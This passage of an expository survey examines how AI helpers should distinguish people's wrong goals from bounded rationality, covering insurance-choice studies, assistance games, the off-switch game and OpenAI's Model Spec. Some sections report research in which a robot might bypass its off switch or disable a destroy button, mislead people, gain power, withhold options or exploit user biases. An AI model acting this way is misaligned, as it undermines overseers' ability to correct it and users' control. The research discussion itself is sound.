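| Also a tendency to stay with last year's plan | $813 |
| Also missing information and expected hassle | $920 |

With each step, the employees look less cautious. Much of their apparent preference for safety was inertia, and some of the rest was confusion or a wish to avoid paperwork.

This matters for anyone thinking of abolishing the generous plan, as the firm did in 2013. Taking it away hurts employees who chose it because they fear large bills, but those who chose it because they thought the other plan excluded their doctor will find out that it doesn't. Handel and Kolstad estimate that the added risk would cost the average person who had chosen the generous plan $148 in the model with inertia alone and $62 in the model with all the frictions.

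The total loss to these employees falls much less, from $874 to $788. They would lose $726 even if they didn't mind risk at all, and the firm could reduce that loss by lowering the premium.

The change in the estimate could still change a decision. Firms often introduce cheaper plans because people who pay part of their own bills use less unnecessary care. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, which is higher when people cut back more. Without the survey, the firm should switch only if the elasticity is at least 0.197, but with the survey the threshold is 0.178. An experiment by the RAND Corporation found an elasticity of about 0.18, between the two thresholds. However, these thresholds assume that all the care people give up is wasteful. If people value that care at the price they would have paid, the thresholds rise to 0.286 and 0.258, both above the RAND estimate.

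The survey didn't fully settle whether the employees were mistaken either. Someone who expects eight hours of paperwork and strongly dislikes it acts as if the cheaper plan had an added cost of about $1,110. This is a real loss only if they are right about the paperwork, in which case it is far larger than the $86 difference between the two estimates of the cost of risk. In their main estimates, Handel and Kolstad assume that none of the loss is real, though they also calculate the case where it is. Their evidence suggests that people were at least partly wrong about the hassle.

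They also assume that confused employees are no more cautious than well-informed ones. If confused employees are more cautious, the method counts some of their caution as confusion.

### When better choices make the market worse

*Information Frictions and Adverse Selection* (Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn, 2018) found that telling confused employees the facts could leave employees worse off on average, because their choices affect what other people pay.

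Suppose three people will have medical bills of $1,000, $3,000 and $5,000, and each values insurance at $100 more than their expected bills because it gives them peace of mind. Insurers can't tell them apart, so they charge everyone the average bill of those who buy. If all three overestimate the value of insurance by $2,000, they all buy it at a price of $3,000, and together they gain peace of mind worth $300.

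Now a helper corrects their beliefs. The healthiest person realises that the insurance is worth only $1,100 to them and drops out. The price rises to $4,000, the average cost of the other two. The person with $3,000 in bills then drops out too, and the price rises to $5,000. Only the sickest person still buys insurance, and the total gain falls from $300 to $100.

The helper's advice to the healthiest person was correct. That person had been paying $3,000 for insurance worth $1,100 and is $1,900 better off without it. But the other two together lose $2,100, nearly all of it because the sickest person now has to pay more. Economists call this adverse selection, because the people who most want insurance at a given price tend to be the most expensive to insure.

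Handel and colleagues used the estimates from the earlier study to simulate a market in which everyone has the cheaper plan and can buy an upgrade to the generous one. With people's actual misunderstandings, 84.6% would buy the upgrade at a price of $5,551. If a policy removed all the frictions, only 9.1% would buy it, at $6,250, and people would be $47 worse off on average. If the policy removed half of the frictions, 73.4% would still buy the upgrade and the average loss would be $16.

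Regulators can limit the damage with risk adjustment, which compensates insurers for covering people with high expected costs. With full risk adjustment, 63.5% would buy the upgrade even after the policy removed the frictions. The average person would still be slightly worse off than if nobody had corrected the misunderstandings, although fewer people would pay far too much for their insurance.

This result depends on the details of the market. In the simulation, medical costs varied a lot, but most people gained little from the extra protection beyond the bills it would pay. Better information therefore sorted people mainly by how expensive they were to insure. Where people differ more in how much they value protection, information can do more good by matching them with the right plan. It can also help if people had underestimated the value of insurance, because more of them would then buy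 it and the price would fall. The simulation also leaves out any savings from people using less unnecessary care, which would favor the cheaper plan.

Even with a perfect diagnosis of each person, a regulator would not know what to do here, because anyone who advises the whole market has to consider the effect on prices. An adviser with one client can reasonably ignore that effect.

### Telling more or telling less

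A standard result in decision theory says that free information can't make a perfectly rational person choosing alone worse off on average, because they could always ignore it. The result doesn't cover people whose choices include random errors.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies when a helpful computer program should withhold information. In an assistance game, a person and a program both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The game is partially observable when neither can see everything that is going on.

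Clearer information helps if the person merely lacks a fact. In one example, a program tries to install software that a person needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. The experiment gains 1 unit if the software is there and loses 2 units if it isn't. A person who can't see whether the installation worked should not run the experiment, since it would lose half a unit on average. If the program switches on the log that records failures, the person can choose to run the experiment only when the software is there, which gains half a unit on average, so the best program reveals its own errors.

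Noise can call for the opposite. In another example, someone is choosing between two settings for a computer command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 unit or 7, with equal probability, but the person doesn't know which is which. The program can show them either a long manual that gives the exact value of each setting or a short summary that says only which setting is better.

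Suppose the person chooses with β = 1. After reading the summary, they know that the better setting is worth 4 units on average, so they choose it 98% of the time and get 4 × 0.98 = 3.93 units. After reading the manual, they know what is at stake. If it is 7 units, they almost always choose correctly. If it is only 1 unit, they choose correctly just 73% of the time. On average they get

½ · (0.73 × 1) + ½ · (0.999 × 7) ≈ 3.86

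The summary is slightly better, even though the manual contains everything in the summary and more. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some situation in which the best program withholds information like this.

The paper explains the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but its calculation ignores length. In the calculation, the summary does better because it hides the fact that sometimes little is at stake, which keeps the person from getting careless. The paper has no experiments with people, so it doesn't show whether real people behave this way.

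More noise doesn't always strengthen the case for the summary. The manual is better whenever β is below about 0.77. With β = 0.5, for example, the person gets 3.71 units from the manual and 3.52 from the summary. Someone this unreliable often makes mistakes even when 4 units are at stake, so it helps them to know when the stakes are 7. A program therefore can't choose between the two for a noisy person without an estimate of how noisy they are.

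### The danger of withholding facts

The summary also stops being better than the manual if the person has a choice that the program doesn't account for. Suppose running the command takes effort worth 2 units, and the person can decide not to run it. Running it is then worthwhile only if the better setting is worth 7, which the person can't tell from the summary. With β = 1 and three options, the same person gets 2.27 units on average from the manual and 1.70 from the summary.

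A program that hides options can do more harm than one that leaves out details. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products. The person could see one quality of every product, and the program could see another quality of only two of them. The program could hide products from the person but could not give them any information. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the best policy was to hide four of the five products, so the program in effect made the choice, although it had less information than the person. When the person chose more reliably, hiding so many products lost too much of the person's information.

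So a helper needs to avoid mistaking an unusual goal for noise. If it doesn't know that the traveller rides the bus for the view of the river, it may treat their choices as noise and remove the bus from their journey planner. The traveller then loses the option they like best, and if they stop taking the bus, the helper will have no evidence that it was wrong.

In some of these games, the program withholds information only because it has no other way to communicate. One program hides the software versions that won't work on the person's computer. If it could send a message, it could leave the whole list visible and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that a program with unlimited, free communication never needs to hide anything from a person who responds in the best possible way. They don't think this removes the problem in practice, because real messages take time to read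 and people may misunderstand them.

Withholding information doesn't have to give anyone a false belief. The person who reads the summary knows that the better setting could be worth 1 or 7, but only because they understand how the program decides what to show them. Someone who thinks the summary is complete may not realise there is more to ask about. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold information and let users override them. The program could show the summary first and add that the manual gives exact values, so that someone wondering whether to run the command would know where to look.

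## How should a helper act when it cannot tell which explanation holds?

A helper that can't tell whether someone is making a mistake can leave the decision to them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this is best for the person. In their game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait so that the person can switch it off.

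Suppose the action is worth 10 units to the person with probability 0.9 and −10 units with probability 0.1, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 10 = 8 units on average. Asking someone who always decides correctly yields 9, because they stop the robot in the bad case. Someone who decides wrongly with probability ε will sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one, so asking them yields

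0.9 · (1 − ε) · 10 − 0.1 · ε · 10 = 9 − 10ε

Asking is therefore better than acting only if ε is below 0.1, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, whoever is wrong less often should decide.

A larger possible loss strengthens the case for asking. If the bad outcome is worth −100, acting at once yields −1 on average, so a robot that cannot ask does best to switch itself off, which yields 0. Asking yields 9 − 19ε on average, which is better than 0 if the person errs less than 47% of the time.

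Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by asking a perfectly rational person before it acts, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action would help or harm them. If the robot already knows exactly what the person wants, asking can't help and may do harm. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Asking is useful only because the person's decision gives information about what is good for them. If the switch worked at random, the robot would have no reason to keep it enabled.

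They also studied people who choose noisily. Their β is 1 divided by the usual rationality parameter, so 0 means perfectly rational and large values mean random choice. If β instead denotes the usual parameter, the person in the first example errs with probability 1 / (1 + exp(10β)), which is below 0.1 whenever β is above 0.22 and about 1 in 22,000 at β = 1. A helper that blames all mistakes on noise will therefore defer on almost every important decision. That is too trusting of someone with a false belief, who may make the same wrong decision every time.

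### What if the errors are not errors?

To estimate ε, the helper has to compare the person's decisions with its own idea of what is good for them. If its list of possible goals is incomplete, it will count some good decisions as errors.

Suppose a helper offers to book the train for a traveller on ten mornings, and the traveller refuses three times. The helper considers only speed, price and comfort. By that standard, the train was worth 10 units on nine mornings and −10 on the other, when it was badly delayed. The helper concludes that one refusal was right and two were mistakes, an error rate of 20%. Booking the train every morning would have been wrong only 10% of the time, so the helper plans to do that from now on.

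But perhaps the traveller refused on the other two mornings because the sky was clear and they wanted to see the river from the bus. The train was then worth −10 on three mornings, and the traveller made no mistakes. The average value of each approach is:

| | The two refusals were mistakes | The two refusals were for the view |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every morning | 7 | 7 |
| Book the train every morning | 8 | 4 |

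Overruling the traveller gains 1 unit a day if the refusals were mistakes and loses 3 if they were not. The helper should therefore keep asking unless it is more than 75% sure that they were mistakes. A high error rate makes it harder to be that sure, because frequent "errors" suggest that the helper's own list of goals may be wrong. The robot arm treated inefficient pushes as a sign of an unlisted goal for the same reason.

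### Advice that tests both explanations

A helper can also make a suggestion and learn from the response. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that does this. Its advice takes the form "have you considered doing this?", and the person remains free to do something else. The assistant starts out knowing neither the person's goal nor their biases, and keeps a probability for each combination of goal and biases.

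In one task, a simulated person plans a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. The assistant doesn't know which of 20 topics interest the person or how much they mind paying for admission. About half of the simulated people have an anchoring bias, which here means they won't consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

Suppose someone turns down a museum two kilometres away. They may dislike museums, or they may like them but have a bias against looking so far from their route. The assistant could suggest a similar museum 300 metres away. Assume, for illustration, that both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, and that a museum lover with the bias would accept this suggestion 80% of the time and someone who dislikes museums 10% of the time. A yes would then raise the probability of the bias from 50% to 89%, and the assistant could suggest nearby sights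 that gradually extend the route towards the first museum.

To predict a response, the assistant assumes that the person first picks the best action they can think of and then chooses between that and the advice, in both cases with noisy rationality. The choices depend on how valuable each option looks to the person, so a bias can lead them to reject good advice. The assistant plans as follows:

1. Draw a possible person, with a goal and perhaps a bias, from its current beliefs.
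2. Simulate how that person would respond to a piece of advice and to the advice that might follow.
3. Repeat this with many possible people, and give the advice that works best on average.
4. Use the real person's response to update its beliefs about both the goal and the bias.

Because the simulations run several steps ahead, the assistant can favour a suggestion that reveals something useful about the person over one that everyone would accept, from which it would learn nothing.

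De Peuter and Kaski ran the day-trip task 75 times. They compared the assistant with programs that first learned the person's goal, by watching them or asking them to compare trips, and then planned the trip for them. They also tested a program that handed control back to the person when it was unsure. From 18 interactions onward, the assistant's advice led to significantly better trips than any of these programs. The assistant also did better after 11 interactions than a version that assumed nobody had the anchoring bias and one that assumed everybody did.

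In the other task, a simulated manager decides how much of each of three products to make, like a baker who may run out of croissants or have to store what doesn't sell. Managers could be optimistic or pessimistic about demand. The table shows the average reward over 20 runs of 50 decisions each.

| Who makes the decisions? | Reward |
|---|---|
| Manager, without help | 123.7 |
| Program, with some decisions handed back to the manager | 163.1 |
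| Manager for the first 10 decisions, then program | 165.6 |
| Manager with advice, or the assistant directly | 175.0 |
| Manager with advice | 185.5 |
| Program that knows the manager's true goal | 187.6 |

The advisory assistant again did significantly better than versions that assumed all managers were optimistic, all were pessimistic or none were biased.

Advice worked well mainly because the simulated people could ignore it when it was bad. The assistant also learned people's goals slightly better than the other programs did, but De Peuter and Kaski think that difference is too small to explain the results. Advice takes up the person's time, however. With few interactions, the manager did best when a program made all the decisions using only its initial guesses.

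One version of the assistant could also make its own changes to the day trip. It beat the other programs after only 8 interactions, partly because it could add distant sights that anchored people would never have considered. Adding those sights is a good idea only if the refusal to look further away is a bias. The simulated people's goals covered topics and admission prices but not a dislike of walking. A real person with a sore knee might refuse the same sights, and the assistant would then override a preference missing from its list of possible goals.

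The tests also gave the assistant an accurate model of how people respond to advice, which De Peuter and Kaski think is unlikely to be available for real people. Someone whose bias makes them accept bad advice would lose the protection that advice is meant to offer. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model could exploit a person's biases to weaken their control.

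### Fitting the help to a person's memory

Different degrees of the same limitation can call for different help. In November 2025, *More Than Irrational* tested this with simulated people who forget. Each person starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze and can look into a room with an object in it, such as a ball. To get the reward, they have to remember the object and walk to the end of the maze that has a matching one.

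At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. If θ = 0.4, someone who looks once still has that memory three steps later 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time. If they look for three steps in a row and then walk for three steps, they have at least one of the three memories 37% of the time. So it makes sense for a forgetful person to stand and look for longer than seems necessary.

The simulated people learned to act as well as they could with the memory they had:

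| Chance of forgetting at each step (θ) | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the right end |
| 0.4 | Stays to look several times |
| 0.7 | Forgets on the way and goes back to check |
| 1 | Guesses without looking |

A program that watched these people could infer θ from their behavior, much as the program for the gem puzzle inferred a goal. It tracked eleven possible values of θ and, for each one, what a person with that value might currently remember. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three trips through the maze.

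The researchers then let a helper use these estimates. The helper knew where the reward was and could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The helper learned to leave people alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and directions when θ was between 0.4 and 0.8, often just before the person had to choose an end. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on directions, because the person would probably forget a reminder at once.

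All of these people wanted the reward, and the helper was given that information. Outside the simulation, someone who walks past the room without looking may have no memory, or may not care which end they reach. Directions would help only in the first case. The helper was also given the rule by which the simulated people forget and had to estimate only one number, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would handle the more complicated ways real people forget.

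### Suggestions that people can check

People may also reject a good suggestion because they can't tell that it is good. A programmer might turn down a complete rewrite of some code because checking it would take all day. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, published in September, modelled this with

P(accept) = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−κ · (gain − ρ · d²)) ]

Here the gain is how much better the proposal is for the user than what they have now, and d is the size of the change. The number ρ sets how costly it is for the user to check a change of a given size, and κ sets how consistently they respond. With κ = 1, ρ = 0.3 and made-up values for the proposals, the formula gives:

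| Proposal | Gain | Size of change | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent rewrite | 10 | 6 | 31% |
| Small edit that does slight harm | −0.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Useful small fix | 3 | 2 | 86% |

The user is equally likely to reject the excellent rewrite and the harmful edit. An assistant that treats every rejection as a sign of dislike will wrongly conclude that the user doesn't want what the rewrite offers.

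An assistant can learn how much a user can check by seeing whether they accept its proposals. It learns little from tiny proposals, because the effort of checking them hardly matters, or from huge ones, because nearly everyone rejects them. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one that the user will probably reject. In one of their examples, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the assistant learns most from a change of about size 3, where the formula gives a chance of acceptance below 20%.

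Zhu and colleagues' program plans two proposals ahead. For each proposal, it works out what it could infer from a yes or a no and what it would propose next. They tested it on simulated users who start on a shared path that splits into four branches, only one of which leads to their goal. The program can propose any point on the map and gets five attempts. Distant points are harder for the user to check.

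When checking was hard, users reached their goal 51.5% of the time with this program, compared with 21.5% with a program that also learned the user's limits but planned only one proposal ahead, and 20.0% with one that assumed every user had average limits. A program that always proposed whatever seemed most valuable never succeeded. One that was given the user's goal and limits from the start succeeded 99% of the time, so having to learn them still greatly reduced the new program's success. When checking was easier, the new program did no better than the simpler ones.

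In another test, each of two possible goals had a halfway point, and the program could make only two proposals. It always proposed a halfway point first, to find out which goal the user preferred. It reached the preferred goal 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a program that also planned two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer. Users gained only slightly more on average, 4.73 units compared with 4.54, because the preferred goal was worth 5 units and the other was worth 4.

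These results come entirely from simulated users who followed the formula. A rejected proposal only used up one of the assistant's limited attempts, whereas a real user might lose patience after a few proposals they were likely to reject. Zhu and colleagues add that the size of a change may be a poor measure of how hard it is to check. In code, for example, the number of other parts that depend on the edited lines may matter more.

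### Which part of the decision should a helper change?

Some goals take weeks of effort before they bring any benefit. A patient doing physical therapy for a shoulder may skip exercises because recovery seems far away or because the exercises are unpleasant. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) designed a program that decides which of these problems to address. It can temporarily lead the patient to give the future more weight, for instance by asking them to imagine life after recovery, or temporarily reduce the burden of exercising, perhaps with a badge or an encouraging message. The program can also choose to do nothing.

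In a simplified version of their model, each session moves the patient one step closer to recovery. If m sessions remain, recovery is worth 10, each session costs b units of effort and the discount factor is γ, then carrying on is worth

10 · γᵐ − b · (1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹)

Suppose that giving up is worth 0, and that the patient starts with b = 1 and γ = ½. The first kind of help raises γ to 0.7 and the second halves b. The value of carrying on, as the patient sees it, is then:

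| Sessions left | No help | Future counts for more | Less burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With four sessions left, neither kind of help is enough. With three left, both work, and with two left, the patient continues without help. Nofshin and colleagues proved that the best plan in their model always has this pattern, though any of the three stages may be missing. If helping takes a lot of resources, the program may also wait to help until the patient is closer to the goal.

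The best help depends on the person. In one example, a very impatient person who finds the exercises very unpleasant responds only to help that makes the future count for more, and only at the last step before the goal. Someone just as impatient who minds the exercises less responds from the start to help that makes them less burdensome, and needs no help at the last step.

An intervention can work without revealing the cause of the problem. In the table, when three sessions are left, a badge gets the patient to exercise whether the problem is impatience or the unpleasantness of the exercises. This is enough for a helper that only needs to get the patient through the next session, but the helper shouldn't conclude from the badge's success that impatience wasn't the problem.

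Nofshin and colleagues tested their program on 200 simulated people for 15 rounds each. When the people behaved as the model assumed, the program learned how to help them faster than five alternatives, including programs that always gave the same kind of help. It usually remained ahead when the model was slightly wrong. When people's impatience varied a little from step to step, its average score was −7.8, compared with −15.8 for the best alternative. When impatience varied a lot, the two did about equally well. The program did worse than the best alternative when it misjudged how close people were to their goal. The reported results leave out simulated people who couldn't reach the goal even with an ideal helper.

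The program assumes that the patient should continue. Nofshin and colleagues therefore say it should be used only for people who already have a long-term goal, and must not change that goal. Even then, finding the exercises burdensome isn't always a flaw in the patient's decision-making. If the exercises hurt because they are wrong for the injury, a badge encourages the patient to do more damage. Someone who has decided that a perfect shoulder isn't worth months of exercise may also look just like someone who is too impatient. Before offering encouragement, a helper should ask whether the exercises hurt and whether the patient still wants the result.

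### Widening people's options

Could a helper avoid these problems by not inferring goals at all? Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August, propose that it should increase people's power to reach a wide range of goals they might have. For each possible goal g, the helper estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. Their power, in bits, is

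power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals without delay has 3 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more credit for goals that the person can reach reliably. Two certain options are therefore worth more than four options that each work half the time. (Heitzig and Potham allow powers other than 2 but consider it a natural choice.)

Adding options can reduce a person's power, because people choose less reliably from a long menu. If the person wants exactly one item and chooses with noisy rationality, the best number of items under this measure is about exp(β) − 1, which is 6 for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3.

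The measure also gives the helper a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose someone presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching their goal by 1%. If the helper obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again whenever the answers disagree, the discounted chance rises to 0.964, because the person has to make the same mistake twice to get the wrong result. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958 because it adds delay.

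This approach avoids choosing one goal for the person, but the helper still has to explain mistakes. To calculate C(g), it needs a model of the planner that predicts what someone with goal g would do. For Alice, who set out for the cafe and ended up eating donuts, the model has to predict whether someone who wants to eat at the cafe would get past the donut store. If the model leaves out temptation, the helper will overestimate her power to reach the cafe by the short route.

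Treating all goals alike also has a drawback. With β = 2 and six items on the menu, the person gets the one they want only 60% of the time, compared with 88% if the menu had two items including that one. If the helper has good evidence that someone wants either tea or coffee, offering four more drinks makes them worse off, even though it increases their measured power. Heitzig and Potham mention a possible compromise in which the helper gradually gives more weight to the goals the person seems to have.

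Their analysis also points to less welcome behaviour. A robot that greatly increases people's power has a reason to protect itself. In their example, it usually leaves its pause button working, unless people would press the button too often or lose too much help while the robot was off. But it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help permanently. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. In research, it might share discoveries that only it could use, and so gain more power than the people it was supposed to help.

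Heitzig and Potham derived the self-protection result for a simple case with one person, but the last two possibilities are informal predictions. They haven't yet tested the approach in practice, and they call for independent attempts to find its faults. A helper that follows their measure may accept being paused, but its off switch isn't guaranteed to keep working.

### Instructions as the clearest signal

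Companies that run AI systems for the public have to choose a rule before they have a perfect model of their users. OpenAI describes its choice in the Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. Under the version of 29 October 2026, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

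The rule favours the view that people have the right goals. A model that follows it can still conclude that someone has asked for something that won't get them what they want, which is the bounded-rationality explanation. But the model can't simply replace the user's aim with one that seems better, so the rule leaves much less room for the wrong-goal explanation.

Suppose three travellers each ask a model to book the bus. The first says the bus is faster, which was true only under the old timetable, so the model should point out that the train is now faster and let them choose. The second likes the view, so the model should book the bus. The third is collecting loyalty points. The model can mention that the points are worthless, but if the traveller still wants them, booking the bus fits the rule better. Knowing the travellers' reasons makes these decisions much easier than they would be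 if the model could see only past trips.

The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. A model might therefore question an instruction that conflicts with what the user said a minute earlier. This exception fits the bounded-rationality explanation because the evidence of a mistake comes from the user's own aims.

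Other limits apply whichever explanation is true. Users can direct a model only within firm safety limits and the boundaries that OpenAI and the application's developer have set. A model should refuse a sufficiently dangerous request even from someone who knows exactly what they want and how to get it.

Human oversight doesn't depend on the diagnosis either. The robot in the off-switch game may bypass the switch if it is sure enough that the person would use it badly. By contrast, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's new Model Spec, models should remain correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its models don't fully meet them yet.

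Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would face hard cases. Suppose a user asks it in the morning to block Instagram after half an hour, and in the evening asks it to remove the block. Both requests are instructions, so the rule alone doesn't settle which one better reflects what the user values. If the user had agreed to a short wait before any change, like the delays in the social media experiment, the model could honour both. Without such an agreement, it has to decide whether the evening request is a change of mind or a moment of temptation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

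## Is there always a fact about what the person really wanted?

In many of the experiments so far, the person was simulated and had a true goal because a researcher wrote one in. Real people may not have one. Someone who asks a program in the morning to block Instagram, and in the evening to unblock it, may have no settled preference about using it. In that case, "they wanted the wrong thing" and "they went about it badly" could be two descriptions of the same behaviour, with no fact about the person to make either one true.

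### One dislike of losses, two descriptions

Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win them $15 or lose them $10. Perhaps a dollar lost matters no more to them than a dollar gained, but they count losses double when they decide. The toss is then worth ½ · 15 − ½ · 10 = $2.50 to them, and refusing it is a mistake. Or perhaps losses really are twice as bad for them. The toss is then worth ½ · 15 − ½ · 20 = −$2.50, and they are right to refuse.

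Offering the person more bets won't show which description is correct, because the equations of Chan and colleagues imply that the person makes the same choice on every bet whether the doubling happens in the planner or in the reward function. But someone who bets on this person's behalf should accept the toss under one description and refuse it under the other.

### A mistake as a cost of thinking

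We can attribute other mistakes to the objective by adding a penalty for thinking to it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, suggest that many apparent biases come from using limited time and brainpower well, which they call resource rationality. They borrow the standard from computer science, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Lieder (2020) redefines a rational person as someone who thinks in ways that make the best use of a limited mind. A shortcut that sometimes gives wrong answers can meet this standard if a more careful method would take too long.

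A traveller has an old timetable and thinks there is a 10% chance it is out of date. Looking up the new times is worth 20 units over the coming months if they have changed and nothing if they haven't, so looking is worth 2 units on average. The traveller doesn't look. The times have changed, and the traveller spends months on the slower route.

We could say that the traveller cares only about the journeys and wrongly passed up 2 units. Or we could say that looking things up takes the traveller 3 units of effort, so not looking was better by 1 unit and the traveller was unlucky. The table shows that both descriptions fit the same rule, which is to look only if the chance of a change is above 15%.

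| Chance that the times have changed | Value of looking, journeys only | Value of looking, with an effort cost of 3 | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | −2 | Doesn't look |
| 10% | 2 | −1 | Doesn't look |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | Looks |

The traveller makes a mistake in the first two rows of the second column, but in no row of the third. Like the cost of opting out of a pension default, the 3 units may be a real loss or only what Goldin and Reck call a convenient modelling device.

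A helper can sometimes avoid the question. Sending the traveller the new times gains 2 units on average under either description, as long as reading the message takes no effort. Making the traveller look them up gains 2 units under the first description and loses 1 under the second.

Resource rationality would explain nothing if researchers could account for every odd choice by assuming that a better one took too much time or effort. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour. They want to narrow the possibilities by assuming that the mind works efficiently within the limits psychologists have measured. For the traveller, this would mean measuring the effort of looking things up independently, rather than inferring it from the failure to look.

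A person can also make a resource-rational choice and still need help. The traveller who sensibly didn't look still has a false belief and a slow journey. Lieder leads a research group that uses the theory to develop tools to help people set and reach goals.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists who want to help people with inconsistent choices often try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. They treat that choice as the person's true preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell affects choices, for example through hunger or inattention. But nobody has explained how the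 inner agent would arrive at consistent preferences, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, while others received a mug and could sell it back. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

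In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over a healthy one, such as an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. This was true whatever time they would receive the snack. Again, one can call the pattern irrational without knowing whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

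Even perfect reasoning may not settle what a person really wanted. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, memory, logic and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy and how enjoyable each food would be, but these facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth a given amount of health. If they don't, SuperReasoner can take whichever food is displayed more prominently, as Joe does, without making any error in reasoning.

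Some psychologists would expect this result. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, cite Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for the view that people construct their preferences at the moment of choice. The mug experiment fits this view, and so do the experiments in which the irrelevant digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for chocolate. People may have had no particular price in mind beforehand, but the results also fit a fixed price that the digits distorted.

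Defenders of the inner agent could identify it with slow, reflective thinking, which many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking evolved later and may mostly assist the automatic kind. If so, we shouldn't expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

Infante and colleagues also object to correcting people's choices with a formula. In one proposal, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to questions about medical risks. The doctor estimates how far the patient departed from the standard theory of risk by giving too much weight to losses or misjudging probabilities, and then corrects for this. Infante and colleagues reply that someone who has just read that a probability is 1% believes it is 1%, so there is no false belief to correct.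 *Merely means paternalist* also criticises this kind of correction, partly because it imposes an attitude to risk that people may not share.

Infante and colleagues would still let the doctor use the formula to reconcile inconsistent answers, since somebody has to choose a treatment. They object only to the claim that the adjusted answers are what the patient really wanted.

Their critique doesn't cover every mistake. They accept that when several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Price gives the tariffs an objective ranking of a kind that doesn't exist for cake and fruit.

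### What information and time can settle

The two explanations often predict different behaviour once a helper changes the situation. A customer who switches to the cheaper tariff after seeing a price comparison probably wasn't attached to the old supplier. If the traveller looks up the new times when it takes one tap instead of ten minutes, effort was probably the obstacle. Like the earlier test with the correct timetable, these tests assume that the help doesn't change what people like.

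Such tests are less useful for the mug, because neither group of students was missing an obvious fact. With more time to think, the two groups might name closer prices, but they could settle on $3, $7 or somewhere in between. We would not know whether they had discovered what the mug was already worth to them or just made up a value.

Both descriptions of the coin toss assume that the person already knows the odds and the amounts, so repeating this information should change nothing. The one-tap timetable can show that effort affected the traveller's decision, but not whether the traveller had judged that effort correctly.

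### Which corrections do people accept?

Another way to find out is to show people their inconsistent choices and ask what they would change. Infante and colleagues describe how Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, went through this with a puzzle called the Allais paradox. Savage had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table describes each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which wins.

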